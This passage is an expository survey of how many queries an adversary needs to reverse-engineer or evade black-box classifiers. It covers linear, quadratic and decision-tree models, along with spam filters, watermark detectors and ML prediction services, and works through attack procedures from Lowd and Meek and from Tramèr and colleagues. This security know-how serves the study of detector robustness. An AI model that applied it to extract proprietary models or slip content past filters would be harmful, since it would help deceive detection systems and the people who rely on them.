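If a designer ensured that no query could rule out more than 1% of the candidates, an attacker would need thousands of queries instead of 128, which is still far fewer than guessing a key takes. The number would approach the one in the last row only if each query ruled out almost none of the candidates.

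Hayashi and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose that for some group of candidates, every query has an answer that rules out less than a share β of the group. If a teacher always gives that answer, more than half of the group remains after 1/(2β) queries. So a secret can be found in a number of queries polynomial in its size if and only if every group of two or more candidates has a good query, where β may shrink at most polynomially as the secret grows.

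An attack can start slowly and still need few queries overall. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) constructs a secret in two parts, the first of which determines where the n bits of the second can be read. In the worst case, any strategy needs at least n/2 queries to halve the candidate set. Once the learner has found the right place, another n queries reveal the second part. An evaluator who stopped a test early because the candidate set was hardly shrinking could therefore overestimate the detector's strength.

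### The extended teaching dimension

Log₂ N does not depend on which queries are available. A better measure is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns define in *On the Complexity of Teaching* as the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to identify any target in the class for a learner. The threshold detector needs two examples, the last input it passes and the first it flags, while a key needs only one, the key itself. By this measure the key is easier to identify than the threshold, because the teacher, unlike an attacker, already knows where to look.

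Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, extended the definition to deal with this, building on work by Moshkov from 1983. Take any way of labelling all the inputs, including labellings that no candidate produces. Count the fewest inputs one has to check so that at most one candidate agrees with the labelling on all of them. The extended teaching dimension E is the highest such count over all labellings. If Q is the smallest number of queries that is always enough to find the secret, then, in the form that Bshouty gives,

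max(E, log₂ N) ≤ Q ≤ (E / log₂ E) · log₂ N + E.

For the threshold detector, E is 2. If a labelling passes some input and flags the next one, those two inputs leave at most one threshold. Otherwise, it either flags the lowest input or passes the highest, and that one input leaves at most one threshold. So the lower bound is max(2, 128) = 128, which halving achieves, and the upper bound is (2/1) · 128 + 2 = 258.

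For the key, the labelling that determines E is the one that rejects every key. No real login check does this, but an attacker who sees only rejections must try all but one of the keys to rule them out, so E is 2¹²⁸ − 1. The lower bound is then 2¹²⁸ − 1, which is the actual number of guesses needed in the worst case, and the upper bound is about 2¹²⁹.

The lower bound holds because, if the answers match the worst labelling, an attacker who has made fewer than E queries still has at least two candidates left. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) states that finding the right candidate is at least as hard as proving that no candidate fits. For example, proving that no key fits a lock requires trying every key.

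Bshouty's proof of the upper bound describes an attack. If some query splits the candidates reasonably well, the attacker sends it. Otherwise, nearly all candidates agree on each input, and the attacker labels each input with the majority's answer. The attacker then checks this labelling with at most E queries. If all the answers match, at most one candidate is left. If one does not, it rules out nearly all the candidates, and the attacker continues with the rest. Moshkov found classes for which this upper bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

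Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, prove a simpler version, in which Q lies between E and E⌈ln N⌉. For the threshold this gives an upper bound of 2 × 89 = 178, which is closer to the true value than 258, but for the key the bound is much looser. They also describe a related result from *How many queries are needed to learn?* by Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues (1996). If fixing one bit of the input always gives another member of the class, the ordinary teaching dimension is enough to decide whether polynomially many queries suffice. Key checks do not satisfy this condition, because fixing one bit gives a check that ignores that bit and so accepts either two keys or none.

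Linear boundaries can resemble either case. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives the example of a straight line separating the corners of a regular pentagon. There are 20 ways to do this, so at least five queries are necessary, and querying all five corners is enough. With 1,000 points on a circle, there are 999,000 ways, and the lower bound, log₂ N, is about 20 queries. But the line may cut off a single point, and an attacker who keeps getting the answer "not flagged" must try 999 points to find out which.

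An attacker who starts with one flagged point and one unflagged point needs far fewer queries. The flagged points form an unbroken arc, so the attacker can find each end by binary search, using at most 19 queries in all. The two starting points let the attacker skip the part of the problem that resembles guessing a key.

### Pseudorandom functions

All these bounds count queries and ignore the computation needed to choose them. The usual rule is to send the query that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and Bshouty reports that this uses a number of queries within a factor of ln N of the minimum. To apply the rule, the attacker must know how many candidates fall on each side of the split, which takes one subtraction for a threshold but can be impractical for more complicated classifiers. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) estimates both counts because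 exact counting is generally infeasible.

Cryptographers exploit this difference between having information and being able to use it. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish it from a function whose output for each input was chosen by a coin toss, even if the program can query it on inputs of its choice. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* credits the idea to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, and notes that such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

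Suppose a detector flags an input when a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key outputs 1. If different keys give unrelated answers, each query rules out about half of the remaining keys, and after 140 queries the right key is almost certainly the only one left. The attacker therefore needs about as many queries as for the threshold. But the attacker still has to compute which key fits the recorded answers, and if the function is sound, no known method is much faster than trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. An evaluator who counted only queries would miss this computation and rate the detector as weak.

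Copying the detector without finding the key is no easier. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant with observing that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn, even with chosen queries. The argument, which *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) spells out for random examples, turns any successful learner into a test for pseudorandomness. The test collects the function's answers on a number of inputs, trains the learner on them, and has it predict the answer on one more. The prediction is right about half the time if the function is truly random, but nine times in ten if it is pseudorandom and the learner reaches, say, 90% accuracy. Repeating the test would therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which by definition no efficient program can do.

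Such functions can be simple. Naor and Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates are enough to compute such a function if certain products of two primes are hard to factor. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, so it is a linear classifier with equal weights. A classifier built from five layers of these gates can be practically impossible to recover, even though a single linear boundary is easy to recover.

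The other direction also holds for any typical class of circuits. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that such a class is hard to learn exactly when it contains pseudorandom functions. As *Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019) states the result, a class without pseudorandom functions has a learner that makes few errors using chosen queries. The learner's running time may grow faster than any polynomial, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical attack on a particular detector.

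### Why a detector must treat similar inputs alike

A pseudorandom spam filter would be nearly impossible to copy and very easy to evade. Changing one word would give a message a new 50% chance of passing, so a spammer would need about two attempts to get it through. The filter would also flag half of all legitimate mail. A designer could reduce the false alarms by flagging an input only if 30 pseudorandom bits are all 1, which happens about once in a billion inputs. But a watermark reader built this way would almost certainly fail to detect the watermark after someone saved the picture at slightly lower quality.

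A useful detector has to give the same answer to most inputs that differ only slightly, whereas a pseudorandom function gives unrelated-looking outputs for similar inputs. If the neighbours of a flagged input are also flagged, they form a region with an edge. An attacker who has one input inside the region and one outside can often blend the two in different proportions and find a point on the edge by repeatedly halving the gap between them. Twenty queries locate this point to within a millionth of the distance between the two original inputs. The number of such points the attacker needs depends on the number of features and the shape of the boundary.

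In *Identification of Secret Algorithms Using Oracle Attacks*, a January 2011 report to the US Air Force, Craver compares the effort needed to find each kind of secret. Finding an n-bit key typically takes effort proportional to 2ⁿ, or at least effort that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Reverse-engineering a watermark detector takes only polynomial and often linear effort, which Craver calls "a surprising deficiency of watermarking systems". His n is the number of bits for a key and the number of features for a detector, but if each feature's weight has a fixed number of bits, effort that is linear in features is also linear in bits. The comparison applies to the detectors that people had built, and Craver proposed random dot watermarking to make the effort exponential.

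In one of Craver's experiments, a watermark detector had a false alarm rate on the order of 10⁻³³, so a random picture would set it off about as rarely as a random guess finds a 110-bit key. But Craver's group estimated this rate with about 1,000 queries. They added more and more noise to a marked picture until the detector no longer found the mark. The amount of noise it tolerated revealed its threshold. The method relies on the detector using normalised correlation, which compares the direction of a picture's features with that of the watermark and ignores their overall strength.

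## Counting the queries for a linear boundary

A linear detector flags an input when the weighted sum of its features, w·x, exceeds the threshold T, so its boundary is the set of points where w·x equals T. With two features the boundary is a straight line, with three it is a flat plane, and with 128 it is a flat surface of 127 dimensions. Because the boundary is flat, a limited number of points on it determines the rest. A detector with 128 features has 129 secret numbers, the 128 weights and the threshold, but multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no label. An adversary who sees only labels therefore has 128 unknowns to find.

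### Solving for the weights with scores

A logistic regression returns the estimated probability p that an input belongs to the flagged class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x − T)), and therefore ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x − T.

The second form turns every answer into a linear equation in the weights and the threshold. If the small spam filter worked this way, it would give an empty message a probability of about 0.000006, from which the adversary could compute that w·x − T is −12. The 129 secret numbers in the running example therefore take 129 queries, provided that no equation follows from the others. The adversary can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch, so a delay before each answer gives no protection.

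Tramèr and colleagues first tried this on logistic regressions that they had trained on public data and ran on their own computers. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

Tramèr and colleagues needed more queries on Amazon's service, for reasons unrelated to the boundary. The model for images of digits had ten classes and 64 features, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns and took 650 queries. The model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries because Amazon, by default, replaced each numerical feature with a set of yes-or-no features, one for each range of values, and the adversary had to search for the edges of these ranges. A model with two original features took 278 queries for the same reason, although three would have been enough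 if Amazon had used the features unchanged. The attack on the income model lasted two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. On BigML, a competing service, they used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree, which does not have a linear boundary. All these figures date from early 2016 and depend on what the two services returned at the time.

### Finding boundary points with labels

An adversary who sees only labels needs several queries to get each equation. They repeatedly halve the segment between a flagged and an unflagged input to find a point where w·x = T. For the small filter, a search from the empty message towards a message with 100 links stops at 4 links, and a search towards 100 capitalised words stops at 12. So 4w₁ = T and 12w₂ = T, which means the weight for links is three times the weight for capitalised words.

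With 128 features, the adversary needs 128 such points, none of which is a linear combination of the others. Each point takes 20 halvings, with one query per halving, for a total of 2,560 queries. The adversary can then fix the scale, for example by setting the threshold to 1 if it is positive, which leaves 128 equations with 128 unknowns. If the adversary has only one flagged input, slightly altered versions of it will usually be flagged too and can serve as the other starting points.

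The boundary points should also lie far apart. If the adversary had found the points (4, 0) and (3.9, 0.3) on the small filter's line, an error of 0.05 in one of them could turn the estimated line by about 9 degrees. With the points (4, 0) and (0, 12), the same error would turn it by about a quarter of a degree.

Researchers discovered this kind of attack on watermark detectors before anyone applied it to spam filters. Many watermark detectors multiply each pixel by the corresponding value of a secret pattern, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold, so they are linear classifiers whose weights are the watermark. In 1997 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described an attack in which the adversary degrades a marked picture until the detector only just recognises it, then alters individual pixels to see which changes switch the answer. In *Watermark estimation through detector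 analysis*, Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998) pointed out that a detector must contain a secret K to work. They asked whether an adversary could deduce K from a public black-box detector, and how complex the deduction would be, for a large class of watermarking schemes. Lowd and Meek published their procedure for classifiers in 2005 and cited no work on watermarks.

### One line search per feature

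Lowd and Meek start with a flagged input and an unflagged input, then change the flagged input's features one at a time to match the unflagged input's. The label must change at some point. The inputs just before and after that change differ in a single feature. They call this pair of inputs a sign witness because it shows whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. Finding a sign witness takes at most n queries for an input with n features.

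Suppose that the small filter accepted fractional values. The adversary has a flagged message with 5 links and 4 capitalised words and an unflagged one with 2 links and 4 capitalised words, which together form a sign witness for links. The scale is arbitrary, so the adversary sets the weight of links to 1. Repeatedly halving the interval between 2 and 5 links gives a boundary point at about 2.67 links. Removing one more link produces a message at (1.67, 4), whose score is exactly 1 below the threshold. The adversary then adds capitalised words, doubling the step until the filter flags the message and then halving the last interval. The label changes after 3 more words, which offset the removed link, so a capitalised word has weight 1/3. The first boundary point then gives the threshold, 2.67 + 4/3 = 4. The recovered rule, x₁ + x₂/3 > 4, is the original rule divided by 3.

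With more features, the adversary repeats the last search for each of them. The search would never end for a feature with weight zero. Lowd and Meek avoid this by assuming a smallest possible ratio δ between any two non-zero weights. The adversary first changes the feature by 1/δ in both directions, and treats its weight as zero if the label is the same both times.

This procedure provably finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers. For each feature, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and the logarithm of the ratio between the weights. Because a computer stores weights with a limited number of digits, a small enough ε gives them exactly, except for their common scale.

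For the detector with 128 weights, suppose that no non-zero weight is more than 1,000 times another and that ε is 0.01. Each of the 127 remaining features then takes 2 queries for the zero test, up to 10 for the doubling (or halving) and 9 for the final interval, which makes up to 2,667 queries for all of them. The sign witness and the first search bring the total to about 2,800.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the procedure against their logistic regressions with the probabilities removed. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as solving equations. At the same ratio, the detector with 128 weights would take 6,450. This is more than twice the estimate of 2,800, but the two figures refer to different tolerances, because Tramèr and colleagues judged a copy by how often it disagreed with the original and not by the error in each weight.

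A cruder method trains a copy on random queries, sends new queries close to the copy's boundary, and retrains. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. The method worked about equally well when the adversary could control only the raw input and the service converted categories into yes-or-no features. The line searches do not work under that restriction, because the adversary can't vary one feature continuously while holding the others fixed.

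An adversary who can't choose inputs still learns something from observed labels. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which other labels follow from a given set. Suppose the small filter is linear and, of two messages with 4 capitalised words each, it passes the one with 2 links and flags the one with 5. It must then pass every message with 4 capitalised words and fewer than 2 links, and flag every one with 4 capitalised words and more than 5 links. A standard optimisation program can test whether any label is already determined. An owner could use the same calculation on a log of past queries to see how much of the feature space an adversary could already label.

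### The minimum number of labels

Any method that sees only labels needs some minimum number of queries, which is easy to calculate for a linear boundary. Suppose first that the threshold is zero, so the boundary passes through the origin. Then only the direction of w matters, and we can scale w to length 1. The candidate set is the surface of the unit sphere in n dimensions, and the adversary must return a direction within ε of the true one.

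There are at most 2^q sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the adversary can return at most 2^q different directions. Each is acceptable only if the true direction lies in a cap of radius ε around it. The adversary can therefore succeed for every true direction only if these caps cover the whole sphere.

On a circle, the cap is a short arc and covers about ε/π of the circumference. On an ordinary sphere it covers exactly ε²/4 of the surface. In n dimensions its share is always less than ε^(n−1), so covering the sphere takes more than (1/ε)^(n−1) caps. Hence

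q > (n − 1) · log₂(1/ε).

For n = 128 and ε = 0.01, this is 127 × 6.644 = 843.8, so the adversary needs at least 844 answers. Requiring success in only half of all cases would lower this minimum by just one answer. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 0.57 degrees, and two planes at that angle classify about 0.3% of inputs differently when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. The share may be higher for real inputs if many of them lie close to the boundary.

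The minimum does not apply to scores, because a probability reported to 16 digits can carry far more than one bit. This is why 129 scores are enough.

### A method within a factor of three

Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2017), give a method with an upper limit on the number of queries. They credit Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni with showing that any method needs a number of labels at least proportional to n · log(1/ε), so their method is optimal up to a constant factor. The method also handles noisy answers, but the counts below assume correct ones.

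The method reduces a problem with many features to a series of problems with two. Suppose the small filter had a threshold of zero and both features could be negative. The direction of its weights, 3 and 1, is then an angle of 18.4 degrees on a circle. The filter flags the input (1, 0), so the angle is between −90 and 90 degrees. It also flags (0, 1), so the angle is between 0 and 90 degrees. It flags (1, −1) because 3 − 1 is positive, so the first weight is larger than the second and the angle is below 45 degrees. A fourth answer narrows the range to between 0 and 22.5 degrees. Each answer halves the remaining arc, so after k answers the midpoint is at most π/2^k from the true angle. Getting within ε of the true angle takes log₂(π/ε) answers, rounded up.

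With more than two features, the adversary keeps all but two at zero and finds the angle between the weights of those two. The adversary then treats the two as a single combined feature, always changing them together in the proportion just found, pairs it with another feature and repeats the search. Each search reduces the number of features by one, so 128 features take 127 searches.

The errors of the searches add up. Chen and colleagues prove that if each search has an error of at most ε, the final direction has an error of at most 5ε(n − 1). Limiting each search's error to 0.01/(5 × 127), or about 0.0000157, therefore keeps the final error within 0.01. Each search then takes log₂(π/0.0000157) = 17.6 answers, rounded up to 18. The total is 127 × 18 = 2,286 queries, about 2.7 times the minimum. At Amazon's 2016 price, they would have cost 23 cents.

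A designer gains little by requiring more accuracy or adding weights. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises each search to 21 answers and the total to 2,667. Doubling the number of weights to 256 instead raises the total to 255 × 19 = 4,845. By comparison, doubling a key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the average number of guesses by 2¹²⁸.

The order in which the adversary pairs the features does not change the total number of queries, but it affects how long the attack takes if answers are slow. The adversary can pair all 128 features at once, then pair the 64 combined features, and so on for seven stages. The searches within a stage are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the attack needs 7 × 18 = 126 rounds. At one round per day, it would take about four months, whereas sending the 2,286 queries one per day would take more than six years.

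Chen and colleagues compared the method with four others on simulated boundaries with 25 and 50 features. For the same number of queries, its estimates were the most accurate, and it ran about a thousand times faster. An adversary could in principle choose each query to halve the volume of the candidate set instead, but such queries are very hard to find in many dimensions.

An unknown threshold T is equivalent to a 129th weight, −T, on a feature that always equals 1, so the boundary is again a plane through the origin. The minimum rises to 128 × 6.644, or 851 answers, and the method's total rises to 128 × 18 = 2,304. Most of the searches would require setting the added feature to zero, which the adversary can't do, but making the other features very large has nearly the same effect because the threshold then hardly matters.

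If the detector rejects such large values, the adversary can first find a boundary point p by binary search, with about 20 queries, and treat it as the new origin. For an input p + y, w·(p + y) > T exactly when w·y > 0, so the result no longer depends on T. A small error in p does little harm as long as y is much larger than the error. But the search for p requires one flagged and one unflagged input, and for some linear detectors a flagged input is almost impossible to find.

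### A linear classifier that is a key check

Suppose that a detector has 128 features and accepts only the values 0 and 1, so that every input is a string of 128 bits. Its designer draws a random 128-bit key and gives each feature a weight of +1 where the key has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. If the key contains m ones, the key itself scores m. Any other string either misses a 1 or has a 1 in the wrong place, and each such mistake lowers the score by 1. So

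w·x = m − (number of bits in which x differs from the key).

With the threshold at m − 1, the detector flags only the key. For the three-bit key 101, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, and the threshold is 1. The key scores 2, the strings 111, 100 and 001 score 1, and the other strings score less.

This linear classifier is a 128-bit key check, so finding the one string it flags takes 2¹²⁸ − 1 queries in the worst case. Knowing that the boundary is linear does not reduce that number. Real login systems do not check keys with a weighted sum, but the example shows that linearity alone does not make a detector easy to reverse-engineer.

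If the same detector also accepts other numbers, the general methods recover its weights with a few thousand queries. An adversary who knows that every weight is +1 or −1 needs only 128 queries. To find a weight, the adversary sets its feature to 1,000 and the rest to 0, which gives a score of 1,000 or −1,000. The threshold lies between −1 and 127, so the detector flags this input exactly when the weight is +1. Each query reveals one bit of the key, and the adversary can send all 128 in one batch. The weights and threshold are the same in both cases, so the difference between 128 queries and 2¹²⁸ − 1 comes entirely from which inputs the detector accepts.

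A lower threshold also reduces the count, even if the detector accepts only bits. Suppose the detector flags every string that differs from the key in at most r places, where r is less than 64. The adversary submits random strings until the detector flags one. Flipping all the bits of that string gives one that the detector must reject. The adversary can get from the first string to the second by flipping one bit at a time, and a binary search along this path takes 7 queries to find a step where the label changes. The flagged string just before that step differs from the key in exactly r places. Flipping one of its bits leaves it flagged only if that bit was wrong, so another 128 queries, one for each bit, reveal the whole key.

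| Wrong bits tolerated | Random queries to find a flagged string | Further queries to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0 |
| 16 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 135 |
| 32 | 160 million | 135 |
| 48 | 340 | 135 |

The middle column gives averages. Choosing the strings better could reduce them by at most about half, because each rejected string rules out only the keys within r bits of it. Almost all the work is therefore finding the first flagged input. An adversary who starts with one, as Lowd and Meek assume, skips that work, and in the first row already has the key. With a watermark detector, anyone who owns a marked picture already has a flagged input.

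### Yes-or-no features and spam filters

Lowd and Meek's hardness result for yes-or-no features concerns a different difficulty, that of deciding whether a feature can ever change the label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete by encoding subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They use the numbers as a detector's weights and the target as its threshold, then add one more feature with a weight between 0 and 1. Because the other weights are whole numbers, the added feature can change the label only if some of them add up to exactly the threshold.

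For example, with weights of 3, 5 and 9 and a threshold of 12, the additional feature matters because 3 + 9 = 12. With a threshold of 11, it never matters because no selection of the weights adds up to 11. This is easy to check for three weights, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for every long list.

The difficulty here is computational and would remain even if the adversary could read all the weights. The key check, in contrast, takes an enormous number of queries even with unlimited computing power. Neither example proves that an ordinary spam filter is hard to attack, since an ordinary filter flags many messages and is not built around a puzzle.

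Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had marked as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, two common ways of choosing the weights. The filters had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, and the simulated adversary could add or remove only words from a given list. The adversary started each attack with one spam message and one legitimate message, and tried to find an unflagged message close to the spam. The following counts therefore measure evasion rather than recovery of the weights. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list.

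| Words available | Naive Bayes, median queries | Naive Bayes, maximum | Maximum entropy, median queries | Maximum entropy, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 656,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 at random | 23,000 | 755,000 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

These query counts are much higher than the few thousand needed for 128 continuous weights, partly because there are many more features and partly because a word is either present or absent, which rules out line searches. They are still far lower than the number of guesses needed to find a secret key. With 23 times as many words to choose from, the median rose by a factor of 10 to 13, so the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of words.

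The table leaves out the attacks that failed at the first step. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the adversary never found a word that changed the label, because features outside the message body had too much influence. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer could get around this by changing the subject line or starting with another pair of messages. They also designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, so the counts probably overstate how many queries a skilled spammer would need.

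### Explanations in place of labels

Some services return an explanation rather than a bare label or a score. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might state the smallest change that would have led to approval. This is called a counterfactual. Otto and colleagues note that banks often use linear models because regulators want decisions to be explainable, so linear boundaries and explanations are likely to occur together.

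They prove that a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary. Suppose the small filter, again with fractional values allowed, flags a message with 5 links and 4 capitalised words and returns (2.9, 3.3) as the nearest unflagged point. The shortest path from a point to a straight line is perpendicular to the line, and so is the direction given by the weights. The change from (5, 4) to (2.9, 3.3) is 2.1 links and 0.7 capitalised words, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. The new point lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 3 × 2.9 + 3.3 = 12. With 128 features, the same calculation recovers the boundary from one explanation, and one label shows which side of it the detector flags.

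This works for ordinary distance and any other mathematically smooth measure of distance, but it fails if the service measures distance by adding up the changes in all the features. The nearest unflagged point is then (2.67, 4), because removing links lowers the score fastest. The adversary learns one boundary point and that links have the larger weight, but not how much larger. Otto and colleagues show that n + 1 explanations are enough in this case, or 129 for the running example. The first gives a direction that leads to the boundary, and the other 128 each give an independent point on it. If the first inputs lie exactly on the boundary, the number can rise to 2n − 1, or 255.

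Otto and colleagues also consider explanations with a safety margin, where the suggested point must stay on the other side of the boundary even after a small disturbance. If the adversary knows the size of the margin, each explanation must come with a label, so the total doubles to 258 when the distance is not smooth. They recommend both a non-smooth distance and a margin to make a linear model more private. Totals of 129 and 258 are much larger than one explanation, but still well below the 844 labels that any label-only attack needs. An explanation contains a value for each of the 128 features, whereas a label contains one bit.

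Their summary of earlier results understates the number of label queries needed. The total it lists for Lowd and Meek's procedure grows with log(1/ε) and the length of the weights but not with the number of features. Lowd and Meek give that figure for a single feature, so the total for 128 weights is roughly 128 times as large.

The results for explanations assume that features can take any real value and that the service always returns the nearest point, though many explanation programs only look for a reasonably near one. If the small filter counted in whole numbers, the nearest unflagged message to (5, 4) would be (3, 3), and an adversary who applied the same calculation would infer the rule 2x₁ + x₂ > 9. That rule flags a message with no links and 10 capitalised words, but the real filter lets it through.

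## Counting the queries for curved and many-piece boundaries

A flat boundary in 128 dimensions has 128 unknowns, and an adversary who sees only labels can find each of them with about 20 queries. Many detectors have boundaries that curve or consist of many flat pieces. These take more numbers to describe, and the query count usually rises accordingly. But a boundary that takes few numbers to describe can still take many queries to find, because the adversary also has to find the inputs whose labels reveal it.

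### Rules made of yes-or-no conditions

A conjunction, which flags an input only if several conditions all hold, takes the fewest queries to recover. Suppose a spam filter has 128 yes-or-no features and flags a message only if it contains a link, contains capitals and does not mention the recipient's name. Lowd and Meek show that an adversary who has one flagged message can recover such a rule with one query per feature, so 128 queries here. For each query, the adversary submits the flagged message with a single feature reversed. If the filter no longer flags it, that feature belongs to the rule, and its original value shows whether the rule requires the feature to be present or absent.

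This takes 128 queries, which the adversary can send in one batch. No method can do better in the worst case, because any subset of the 128 features could make up the rule. That leaves 2¹²⁸ rules consistent with the first flagged message, and telling them apart takes at least 128 yes-or-no answers.

Most of the difficulty is in finding a flagged message. A conjunction over all 128 features flags only one string, so it is a key check, and an adversary who has a flagged input already has the key. An adversary without a flagged message has to find one by trial. A random message meets k conditions with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the search takes about 1,000 attempts for ten conditions and about a trillion for forty.

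Lowd and Meek also consider a filter with a list of rules, each naming k features. The filter flags a message if it contains all the features of at least one rule. Logicians call such a list a monotone k-DNF formula. To test whether a rule is on the list, the adversary submits a message containing only that rule's k features. The filter flags it only if the rule is on the list. Testing every possible rule takes one query for each way to choose k of the n features, and this number grows in proportion to nᵏ for a fixed k.

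| Features per rule | Queries for 128 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 2 | 8,128 |
| 3 | 341,376 |
| 5 | 265 million |
| 64 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ |

Any combination of the possible rules could be the secret list, so an adversary who wants to be sure of the whole list can't use fewer queries than this. An adversary who has a flagged message can find one rule in at most 128 queries, by deleting features one at a time and restoring any whose deletion gets the message through, until only the features of one rule are left. With ten flagged messages that trigger ten different rules, the adversary could find all ten in at most 1,280 queries. Most of the queries in the table are needed to prove that the list contains no other rules.

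Lowd and Meek's detector that flags every input except two can also be described briefly, by two 128-bit strings. That is about as many bits as a few conjunctions take, but an adversary who has one of the strings needs about 2¹²⁷ queries on average to find the other.

### Quadratic and higher boundaries

With continuous features, the simplest curved boundary is quadratic. For two features, the detector flags an input when

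a·x₁² + b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂² + d·x₁ + e·x₂ + f > 0.

The boundary may be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, but the unknown coefficients a to f still enter its formula linearly. If the adversary finds a boundary point at 4 links and no capitalised words, then 16a + 4d + f = 0. Each further boundary point gives another linear equation. As with a linear rule, the common scale of the coefficients doesn't matter, so five well-placed points are enough to determine the curve. One label then shows which side the detector flags.

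A quadratic rule with 128 features has 128 squares, 8,128 products of two different features, 128 linear terms and a constant, which makes 8,385 coefficients. The adversary needs 8,384 boundary points. Finding each point takes 20 halvings, so the total is about 168,000 queries, about 65 times as many as the same method needs for a linear rule. If the detector returns the value of the formula instead of a label, 8,385 queries are enough.

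| Degree of the boundary | Coefficients for 128 features | Label-only queries at 20 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 129 | 2,560 |
| 2 | 8,385 | 168,000 |
| 3 | 366,145 | 7.3 million |
| 4 | 12.1 million | 242 million |

These figures assume that 20 halvings make each point accurate enough. Small errors in the points can grow when the adversary solves thousands of equations together. Ten more halvings would make each point about a thousand times more accurate and raise the quadratic total by only half, to about 252,000. The computation also grows with the degree. For degree 3, just storing the equations takes about a terabyte.

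Tramèr and colleagues describe the same reduction for support vector machines, classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. If the comparison uses a polynomial formula, the machine is a linear classifier whose features are products of the original ones. They propose recovering it by applying Lowd and Meek's line searches to these products. That procedure needs changes, because an adversary can't vary one product and hold the rest fixed. For example, raising x₁ from 2 to 3 also raises x₁² from 4 to 9. Solving equations from boundary points avoids this difficulty, because the points can be anywhere on the boundary.

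The reduction fails for another common comparison formula, the radial basis function, because that function corresponds to infinitely many products. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained and retrained copies of such machines on labels, as they had done for linear boundaries. With 2,050 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. An exact quadratic with 128 features takes far more queries, 168,000, although some of the copied machines had only two features. An approximate copy of a smooth curve can take relatively few queries even when the exact curve has no finite list of coefficients.

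### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Its boundary consists of flat pieces, each at right angles to one feature's axis. Suppose a spam filter first checks whether a message has more than 4 links and, if not, whether it has more than 12 capitalised words. Messages that exceed neither limit reach leaf A and get through. Those over only the word limit reach leaf B, those over the link limit reach leaf C, and the filter flags both groups.

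Tramèr and colleagues noticed that prediction services also returned a confidence score with each answer, and that this score often differed between leaves, so it could be used to identify the leaf. Their path-finding attack starts with a message, say one with 2 links and 3 capitalised words, whose score identifies leaf A. Raising the number of links to 100 changes the score to that of leaf C, so the tree must have a threshold for links somewhere in between, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it at 4. Doing the same for capitalised words finds a threshold at 12 and leads to leaf B. The adversary then repeats the search from B and from C. If two inputs that differ in only one feature reach the same leaf, every value in between does too, so the adversary can skip that interval.

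For a tree with m leaves and d yes-or-no features, the number of queries grows as m·d, so 300 leaves and 128 features would take about 38,000 queries. Continuous features need more queries, and the number grows at most in proportion to m²·d·log₂(b/ε), where b is the range of a feature and ε is the smallest gap between thresholds that the adversary can distinguish.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on trees that customers of the prediction service BigML had made public. They also tried a variant that exploits incomplete queries. When a query left out a feature the tree needed, BigML stopped at the question about that feature, then returned the feature's name and the score stored at that point. The adversary could then follow the tree down from its first question.

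| Tree | Leaves | Distinct scores | Complete inputs: queries | Agreement | Incomplete inputs: queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |

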